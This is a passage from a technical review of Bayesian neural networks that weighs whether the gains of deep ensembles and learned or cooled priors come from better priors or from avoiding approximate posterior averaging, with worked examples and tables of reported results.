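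The proposition is therefore about an idealised ensemble. The posterior depends on the loss summed over all the images, so it is not enough for real ensembles to come close to the ideal in loss per image.

### Why should several members help?

A single maximum-likelihood network also satisfies the proposition. In the two-weight example, a prior with all its probability on (1.5, 1.5) has the same ELBO as the three-point prior, but it predicts 0 at (1, −1) with no epistemic uncertainty. A prior split between (30, −27) and (−27, 30) also has the same ELBO, but it predicts 57 or −57 at that input, which is an absurdly large uncertainty.

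Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are optimal whenever more than one setting of the weights maximises the likelihood, and that their result does not identify which of these priors gives the best uncertainty estimates. They suggest that the most diverse one might work best. In the example, however, the two points can move apart without limit along the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 3, and the predictions at (1, −1) become steadily less reasonable as they do.

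The proposition also doesn't distinguish good networks from overfitted ones. If a network memorised randomly shuffled training labels, its weights would maximise the likelihood of those labels, and a prior concentrated on those weights would maximise the marginal likelihood. So when the prior can be anything, the highest marginal likelihood is no evidence of good predictions.

The data are also used to choose the prior, and conditioning on them then leaves it unchanged. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that one could call these priors too strong, because making the posterior equal to the prior trivialises Bayesian inference. They suggest that a prior concentrated near the maximum-likelihood weights, instead of exactly on them, might give better uncertainty estimates.

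In the one-weight example, every member of an ensemble would have a slope of 3, so the epistemic uncertainty would collapse, as it did when empirical Bayes chose both the prior's mean and its variance. In that case, the overly flexible prior did worse than the restrictive one. Neural networks avoid the collapse because many different weight settings fit their training data, not because the prior is flexible.

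Averaging several members also helps for a more general reason that doesn't involve a prior. As *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) explains, the NLL of an averaged prediction can never exceed the average NLL of the members. This holds whatever distribution the networks come from. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, their average NLL is 0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has an NLL of 0.51. The best member can still beat the ensemble, since the guarantee is relative to the average member.

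Abe and colleagues (2022, 2024), cited by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble also matches its uncertainty estimates. On this account, ensembles give good uncertainty estimates because they are accurate, and the disagreement between members matters less. Hofman and colleagues' active-learning result fits this account. So does the failure of Ovadia and colleagues' doubled networks, since doubling the filters didn't improve accuracy on distorted images.

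Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see the finding as consistent with their view, because a prior made of point masses may induce too little diversity. They also say it is unclear why a flexible prior would help. It might express prior uncertainty better, or ensembles might benefit only because they need no approximate averaging.

### The random starts choose the prior

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, had connected the two approaches in a different way, with a prior that stays fixed. They look for the distribution Q over the weights that minimises

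L(Q) = E_Q[ℓ(θ)] + λ D(Q, P)

ℓ is the training loss, P is a fixed distribution, and D measures how far Q is from P. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, then L is the negative ELBO, P is the prior, and the Q that minimizes L is the Bayesian posterior.

Wild and colleagues minimise L by gradient descent on the distribution Q. They represent Q by a collection of networks and work out how each network should move. With λ = 0, every network follows the gradient of its own loss from its own random start, which is how engineers train a deep ensemble.

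The two papers therefore arrive at the same objective, the average log-likelihood under q. Wild and colleagues remove the prior, while Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues fit the prior to q until the penalty for differing from the prior vanishes. They disagree mainly about whether the result should be called Bayesian.

Wild and colleagues also prove that if the loss has separate minima, the probability that an ensemble member finishes at a given minimum is the probability that its random start lies in the region from which gradient descent leads there. For example, if 70% of starts lead to one minimum and 30% to a deeper one, each member has a 70% chance of finishing at the shallower minimum, however many members there are. This distribution depends on the starting weights and is not the Bayesian posterior, so Wild and colleagues conclude that ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted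 sense of the word".

We can combine the two results in the two-weight example. The gradient of the training loss changes θ₁ and θ₂ by equal amounts, so training never changes their difference. If the starting weights come from N(0, 1), every member of a large ensemble ends training with θ₁ + θ₂ = 3, while θ₁ − θ₂ keeps its starting variance of 2 across members. The ensemble's predictions at (1, −1) therefore have variance 2, the same as under the exact Bayesian posterior with an N(0, 1) prior. At (1, 1), the ensemble's variance is zero, while the exact posterior variance is 0.020.

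Gradient descent has found one of the infinitely many priors that are optimal in Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' sense. But the data determined only the sum of the weights, and all of the ensemble's uncertainty came from the distribution of the starts, which the engineer fixed before seeing any data. In this example the starting distribution acts as an ordinary fixed prior, so calling the result a *learned* prior overstates what was learned from the data. If we add weight decay equivalent to an N(0, 1) prior, every member converges to about (1.49, 1.49) and the uncertainty disappears. Ensembles of networks with many separate minima don't collapse in this way, and each member's start determines which minimum it reaches.

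Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues rightly reply that their result does not contradict that of Wild and colleagues, because their own prior is learned and the earlier paper's is fixed. But they misstate the earlier paper when they say it considers ensembles Bayesian only if the members train jointly with a term that encourages diversity. Wild and colleagues show that members trained independently can also reach the posterior if each training step combines the gradients of the loss and the log prior with random noise. They call this a *deep Langevin ensemble*, and they also propose a version whose members repel one another.

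On eight small regression datasets, the plain and Langevin ensembles each had the lowest NLL on three, and the repulsive ensemble had the lowest on two. This is weak evidence about well-tuned networks, because the best NLL was 13.70 on the power-plant data and 11.22 on the protein data, far worse than the values of about 2.8 that Wu and colleagues had reported for both.

They attribute the lack of a clear winner to an ensemble having far fewer members than the loss has minima. They illustrated this with 20 members on a one-dimensional loss with 2,000 equally deep minima. Starting from the same points, all three kinds of ensemble ended at the same minima, and 16 of the 20 members each reached a minimum that no other member reached. The noise and the repulsion moved each member only slightly within its valley.

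The question of whether ensembles are Bayesian predates both papers. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021), D'Angelo and Fortuin list six kinds of earlier attempts to interpret ensembles as Bayesian, including one based on bounds on the marginal likelihood. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, which appeared after Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' paper, still holds that ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense, because they do not converge to the true posterior as the number of members grows.

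### Learning the prior directly

If a flexible learned prior explains the success of ensembles, learning such a prior explicitly should work too. The same three authors tried this: Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, learn a distribution over the weights of the last layer and keep one setting for all the others. On the larger networks, the method works as follows:

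1. Train an ordinary network and discard its last layer.
2. Set up a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. Its samples serve as last-layer weights.
3. Train the flow to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training labels. No divergence term is necessary, because the prior equals the approximate posterior.
4. Draw ten last layers from the flow and average their predictions.

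A sufficiently flexible flow could put all its probability on one setting of the weights. Villecroze and colleagues rely on the flow's invertibility to prevent this. When they replaced the flow with an ordinary fully connected network, the distribution collapsed to a single point, as we would expect from an objective that does not reward diversity.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs. The AUROC measures how well the disagreement between a method's sampled predictions separates CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images.

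| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SVHN: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.82% | 0.05 | – | 95.26% | 0.03 | – |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.82% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 95.26% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Dropout | 92.29% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 95.11% | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Learned last-layer prior | 92.85% | 0.06 | 0.94 | 95.23% | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble of five | 94.82% | 0.01 | 0.91 | 96.55% | 0.01 | 0.97 |
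| Five networks with learned priors | 94.78% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 96.52% | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The learned prior was no more accurate than one ordinary network and less accurate than the ensemble. It beat the ensemble at out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on SVHN. The comparison favours the ensemble because it uses five training runs, but the learned prior also did no better overall than methods that need similar compute. One of those, the Laplace method, was clearly badly set up, since an accuracy of 93% with an ECE of 0.70 means that its average confidence was only about 23%.

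Villecroze and colleagues think that restricting the method to the last layer probably limited its performance. That is possible, since the members of an ensemble differ in every layer. They also tried rewarding or penalising the spread of the distribution, and neither improved the results. The experiment therefore gives no direct support to the idea that ensembles succeed through their learned prior, but it tests only a small part of that prior.

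Another approach is to start from an ensemble and replace each point mass with a small cloud of weight settings. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, training 30 networks for each task on image, text and molecule data. They built the clouds with SWAG, a Laplace approximation of the last layer, and a version of that approximation refined by a normalizing flow. They also tried plain weight averaging, which uses only the mean of the weights SWAG collects. The table gives each method's average rank on test log-likelihood, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

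| Method | 1 network | 5 networks | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Plain weight averaging | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

With one network, SWAG's distribution around the trained weights helped a great deal. With 20 networks, the two methods that used no such distribution did best. The Bayesian ensembles of ten or more networks were slightly better at out-of-distribution detection but made worse predictions on ordinary test data.

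Jordahn and colleagues then shrank all the clouds by the same factor on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some shrinkage improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, clouds of intermediate size beat both the full-sized clouds and the plain ensemble, most clearly with five or ten networks. This is the best available support for Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' suggestion that a prior slightly wider than point masses might be better.

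But it may have little to do with priors. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each cloud so that a single network gave good uncertainty estimates, and averaging several well-calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. Shrinking the clouds would correct that underconfidence under any prior.

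## Do the gains come from a better prior or from avoiding approximate averaging?

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues leave open whether deep ensembles succeed because of their flexible prior or because they need no approximate averaging. The same question is open for most of the gains from learned priors.

The *better-prior* explanation is that the isotropic Gaussian gives too much weight to poor functions, so even an exact average would predict badly. A richer or learned prior would improve the average itself. The *avoided-averaging* explanation is that the exact average under the Gaussian would predict well, but the usual approximations to it don't. Methods that average over a few networks, or over networks close to one another, would then succeed because they leave little to approximate. Measuring how well the exact average predicts would help distinguish the two explanations, but nobody can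 compute that average for a large network.

### Three changes with the same effect

Cooling the posterior, learning a smaller prior variance and using a point-mass prior all narrow the posterior. If the approximate average's predictions are too uncertain, each helps, whether or not the original prior was bad.

The earlier example with 1,024 weights and 50 identical inputs shows the problem. The labels average 3 and the noise variance is 1. Suppose the true value at these inputs is also 3. The table gives the expected NLL for a new label at the same input.

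| Prior variance | Exact average | MFVI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.615 |
| 0.1 | 1.456 | 1.458 |

Under MFVI, the narrower prior improves the NLL by about 0.16. Under exact averaging, it worsens the NLL by about 0.04 because it pulls the prediction down from 2.97 to 2.73. The narrower prior helps MFVI only by reducing its excess variance, so someone who ran only MFVI would wrongly conclude that it was the better prior. Keeping the wider prior and cooling the MFVI posterior to T = 0.011 gives an NLL of 1.419, and so does putting all the probability on the posterior mean. Comparing only MFVI scores on familiar inputs can't distinguish these remedies.

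### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions when researchers change the prior or the inference method and hold the other fixed.

| | Better prior | Avoided averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prior, keep the inference method | The new prior helps, and still helps when inference is accurate | Only priors that narrow or simplify the posterior help, and the gain disappears when inference is accurate |
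| Change the inference method, keep the prior | More accurate inference brings no gain, or makes predictions worse | More accurate inference helps, and so does averaging over fewer weights when the method is crude |

The earlier results fall into this scheme as follows:

| What changed | Result | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Simple prior shapes hardly mattered under seven approximate methods (Cheng and colleagues) | Avoided averaging, weakly |
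| Prior | Heavy tails helped fully connected networks under SG-MCMC (Fortuin and colleagues) | Better prior |
| Prior | Priors matched to a Gaussian process helped at T = 1 (Tran and colleagues) | Better prior |
| Prior | A prior learned from many datasets helped under six methods, including HMC (Rochussen and Fortuin) | Better prior |
| Prior | A prior from pretraining cut the error of a single network by ten points (Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues) | Better prior |
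| Inference | HMC beat MFVI by three points on clean images (Izmailov and colleagues) | Avoided averaging |
| Inference | HMC did worse than cruder methods on corrupted images (the same study) | Better prior |
| Inference | MFVI was too uncertain on familiar inputs even with a correct prior (Odgers and colleagues) | Avoided averaging |
| Both | An idealised ensemble has a point-mass prior that equals its own posterior (Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues) | Neither |

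The first row is weak evidence because crude inference can hide the benefit of a better prior. The ensemble supports neither explanation because it changes both the prior and the method of averaging.

### Averaging over scale factors only

If approximating a broad posterior is the problem, averaging over far fewer quantities should help. In *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by two scale factors, one for its row of the weight matrix and one for its column. They learned a distribution over the factors but a single value for each weight, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 2,000 random quantities instead of a million.

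Training goes as follows:

1. Give every factor a Gaussian prior centred on 1. With the standard deviation of 0.1 that they used on CIFAR-10, the two factors together change a weight by about 14% of its size before the data come in.
2. Represent the approximate posterior by a mixture of four components, each with its own mean and variance for every factor. All four share the same weights.
3. Maximise the ELBO over the components and the weights, with ordinary weight decay on the weights. The Kullback–Leibler term grows to its full size over the first two-thirds of training, so the final objective has T = 1.
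4. Average the predictions of networks sampled from all four components.

The table shows their results, averaged over ten runs, on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 36.5 million weights. BatchEnsemble, an earlier method, uses four sets of factors with fixed values.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted images | NLL, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 96.0% | 0.159 | 0.023 | 76.1% | 1.05 |
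| MFVI over all weights | 94.7% | 0.214 | 0.029 | 71.3% | 1.46 |
| BatchEnsemble | 96.2% | 0.143 | 0.020 | 77.5% | 1.02 |
| Random factors, Gaussian | 96.3% | 0.128 | 0.008 | 76.7% | 0.84 |
| Random factors, Cauchy | 96.5% | 0.120 | 0.009 | 80.5% | 0.74 |
| Ensemble of four networks | 96.6% | 0.114 | 0.010 | 77.9% | 0.81 |

MFVI over all the weights was worse than a single network on every score, despite an extensive search for good settings. Averaging over the factors beat the single network on every score and needed no tempering. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 77.3% with full MFVI, 79.8% with a single network and 81.3% with Gaussian factors. On ImageNet, Gaussian factors cut a ResNet-50's NLL from 0.943 to 0.886, close to a deep ensemble's 0.877. For a recurrent network that predicted deaths from hospital records, NLL was 0.221 with every weight random, 0.213 with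 ordinary training and 0.209 with random factors.

Dusenberry and colleagues suspected that full MFVI fails because random weights add noise to training and because priors on every weight regularise too much. The noise comes from the inference method and the excess regularisation from the prior, so their explanation involves both.

The comparison also does not hold the prior fixed. The factors make all the weights in a row or column grow and shrink together, which an isotropic Gaussian prior does not. As in the argument about ensembles, learning one value for a weight is the same as giving it a point-mass prior and choosing the point from the data, so "averaging over fewer weights" and "learning a sharper prior" describe the same procedure.

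Their further experiments vary one part of the method at a time:

- *Which factors are random.* On clean images it made little difference whether the row factors, the column factors or both were random. On corrupted images, making both random gave the best accuracy, NLL and ECE.
- *Spread around each solution.* BatchEnsemble amounts to a mixture of four point masses. Replacing the points with Gaussians improved NLL from 0.143 to 0.128 and ECE from 0.020 to 0.008, although accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly.
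- *Number of sampled networks.* Drawing 25 samples per component instead of one improved NLL from 0.128 to 0.125 on clean images and from 0.84 to 0.77 on corrupted ones.
- *Number of components.* Results improved from one component to eight and declined at 16, probably because the fixed memory budget left room for fewer distinct images in each batch.
- *A tighter bound.* The log of the components' average likelihood gives a closer bound on the marginal likelihood than the average of their log-likelihoods. Training on the closer bound fitted the training data equally well but predicted worse on test data.

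The results on spread and samples count against the simplest avoided-averaging explanation, that less averaging is always better. The last experiment counts against the idea that a closer approximation must predict better, though Dusenberry and colleagues conjecture that the looser bound may just be easier to optimise.

The Cauchy results, often cited in favour of heavy-tailed priors, come from runs that changed the prior and the approximate posterior together, so they don't isolate the effect of the prior. The table also uses four samples per component for the Cauchy but only one for the Gaussian. With four samples each, the Cauchy's lead in accuracy on corrupted images shrinks from 3.8 points to 3.2, and its lead in NLL from 0.10 to 0.06. On ImageNet the Cauchy version was slightly worse than the Gaussian, and Dusenberry and colleagues suspect that heavy-tailed samples make training deep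 networks unstable.

### Fixing most of the weights

A more direct test keeps the inference method fixed and changes only how many weights it treats as random. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma et al., 2022) ran this test with MFVI, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and HMC.

They first proved that fixing most of the weights need not limit what a network can express. A network with n outputs can approximate any continuous predictive distribution with only n random biases before its last layer, because such a distribution can be written as a fixed function of the input and some random noise, and a wide enough network can approximate that function. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

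The table shows MFVI on the same Wide ResNet-28-10, averaged over three runs.

| Random weights | CIFAR-10: accuracy | NLL | CIFAR-100: accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

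The first two rows used tuned settings and the others did not, which favours full MFVI. Making only the input layer random beat full MFVI but just matched the ordinary network, which has no random weights, so its advantage came from avoiding the harm done by full MFVI. Making the output layer and last block random gave a better NLL than the ordinary network, so some averaging was useful.

With both the Laplace approximation and SWAG, making only some of the weights random worked better than making all of them random. With the same kind of Laplace approximation, a network with random input and output layers slightly beat a fully random one that had 900 times as many random weights. SWAG over all the weights beat an ordinary network, but SWAG over only the input layer and the first block did even better.

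These results fit either explanation, because fixing a weight removes both the error in approximating its distribution and the spread that the prior gives it. HMC can separate the two effects. If approximation error were the only problem, then with accurate sampling, averaging over all the weights should do at least as well as averaging over some of them.

Sharma and colleagues trained small networks on regression datasets, then used HMC to sample only the weights with the largest trained values, increasing the number sampled in steps. On ordinary test data, predictions improved and then levelled off, as expected if the gains come from avoiding approximate averaging. When they left the middle tenth of one feature's range out of training and tested on it, predictions improved at first and then got worse as more weights were sampled. Approximation error is unlikely to explain this decline with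 HMC on such small networks, which suggests that the prior or the likelihood is responsible.

In another HMC experiment, on a one-dimensional curve, sampling only the first hidden layer gave error bars about as good as sampling all the weights, in a seventh of the time. But the prior on the sampled weights was also widened to compensate for the fixed ones, so the experiment changed both the prior and the averaging.

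### How exact is the reference?

The poor HMC results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images are among the best evidence for the better-prior explanation, but only if the HMC average is close to exact on those images. Sharma and colleagues examined the three chains released with *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* and found that all three chose the same class on 90% of the clean test images, but on fewer than 60% of the images for some kinds of corruption.

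Too few samples per chain could cause such disagreement. To check, they resampled the networks within one chain to create simulated chains, which agreed on more than 94% of the images throughout. The real chains must therefore have explored different parts of the posterior that make different predictions on corrupted images. This weakens the case against the Gaussian prior but doesn't reverse it, because nobody knows whether a fully converged average would do better or worse.

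*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, Lotfi et al., 2022) describes a NeurIPS 2021 competition in which teams submitted predictions from approximate methods. The organisers scored these by how closely they matched predictions from the same HMC reference samples. The competition therefore varied the inference method while keeping the prior fixed.

The winning entries all represented several peaks of the posterior. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) reports the scores of the top three. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match.

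| Entry | CIFAR-10: same top class as HMC | CIFAR-10: distance from HMC | Medical images: same top class as HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several IVON posteriors | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% |
| Several SWAG posteriors, with SG-MCMC | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% |
| Ensemble trained in sequence | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles should not count as a "non-Bayesian" alternative to methods that describe only one peak of the posterior. The result fits the view that good approximations need several peaks, but it is not direct evidence for either explanation. The competition scored entries on closeness to HMC rather than on correct labels, and closeness to HMC and accuracy do not always go together, as shown by the results on corrupted images and for the deep ensembles in Seligmann and colleagues' comparison. Even the winner chose a different class from HMC on about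 a fifth of the CIFAR-10 inputs.

### What a lower temperature trades away

If the gains came only from avoiding approximate averaging, a posterior cold enough to collapse to one network should be best on every score. In *The fine print on tempered posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel tested this by training ten ordinary networks on each of four image datasets, fitting a Laplace approximation to the posterior around each network, and averaging 100 sampled networks per prediction. The coldest posteriors were nearly always the most accurate, but better calibration usually came with lower accuracy. FashionMNIST was the only exception to this trade-off, and the pattern was similar with data augmentation.

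Averaging around one solution therefore barely improved accuracy. Part of the loss may come from their procedure, since the curvature estimate describes a linearised network but they ran the sampled weights through the full one. Sharma and colleagues used linearised predictions instead.

Pitas and Arbel offer an explanation that blames neither the prior nor the approximation. They start from a *PAC-Bayes bound*, which limits the error on new data with high probability. For a chosen temperature T and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution q over the weights satisfies

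average test loss ≤ average training loss + (T/n) × [KL(q ‖ prior) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]

where Ψ depends on the prior, the data source and T, but not on q. At T = 1, the q that minimises the right-hand side is the one that maximises the ELBO. Nothing in the bound favours T = 1, so they argue that anyone who cares about test scores should expect to tune the temperature.

The argument shows that a Bayesian posterior isn't guaranteed to give the best test score on a finite dataset. A correct model does best on average at T = 1, as an earlier section explained, so the argument doesn't show that such a model needs cooling. The distribution that minimises a loose bound can also differ from the one that minimises the test loss.

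Two of Pitas and Arbel's side experiments test more directly which explanation is right. In one, they held the data, prior and temperature fixed and fitted a Laplace approximation with a single variance around each of the ten networks. The networks had similar errors before the approximation, but at some temperatures their errors varied widely after it. Pitas and Arbel attribute this variation to the curvature around each solution. The best temperature therefore depends partly on the approximation, not only on how well the prior and likelihood suit the data.

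In the other, they centred the prior on the trained weights and chose its variance by maximising the marginal likelihood. The best variance was approximately zero, the same collapse as in the one-weight example but in a full-sized network. This left nothing to average, so they fixed the variance at 0.1 instead.

### The case for each explanation

The best evidence that the gains come from a better prior is that the prior from pretraining improved a single network. Neither that network nor its baseline did any averaging, so avoiding it cannot explain the improvement. Some results with accurate sampling also favor a better prior. A prior aligned with the training inputs made HMC more robust to most corruptions, and Sharma and colleagues found that averaging over every weight hurt predictions in a gap in the data. But these gains come from settings where labels are scarce or the test data are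 unusual, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary test set with plenty of training data.

The explanation that the gains come from avoiding approximate averaging is strongest for MFVI. MFVI's excess variance has been proved for linear regression, and the isotropic Gaussian prior did well on clean images once HMC replaced the approximation. Full MFVI also had worse accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fixing the weights in every layer except the input layer recovered the losses. The explanation fits samplers less well, because SG-MCMC can represent correlations between weights, and heavy-tailed or matched priors improved its predictions at T = 1.

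A mixture of the two explanations is more plausible than either alone, because the prior and the approximation both matter most where the data leave the weights undetermined. In the one-weight example, four observations at x = 1 give a forecast variance of 1.2 at that input, and cooling to T = 0.1 reduces it only to 1.02. With 400 observations, the variances with and without cooling are almost identical. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves more generally that if the posterior concentrates on a small region as data accumulate, temperature has no meaningful effect on predictions, even at moderate sample sizes.

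A neural network's weight space has many directions in which the data never concentrate the posterior. In those directions an accurate sampler reproduces the prior, so a bad prior does the most damage there. MFVI's errors also grow with the number of these directions. A prior that is narrow in the harmful directions improves the exact average and makes it easier to approximate. If this is right, the share of a gain that comes from the prior depends on the inference method.

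There is little evidence on this interaction. Rochussen and Fortuin came closest to testing it by comparing two priors under six inference methods, but only on three artificial problems and one of rainfall prediction. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a full-sized image network but did not train an ensemble under their learned prior. Dusenberry and colleagues never sampled their scale factors with HMC, so their good results at T = 1 could come from a model that suits the data or from a posterior that is easy to approximate.
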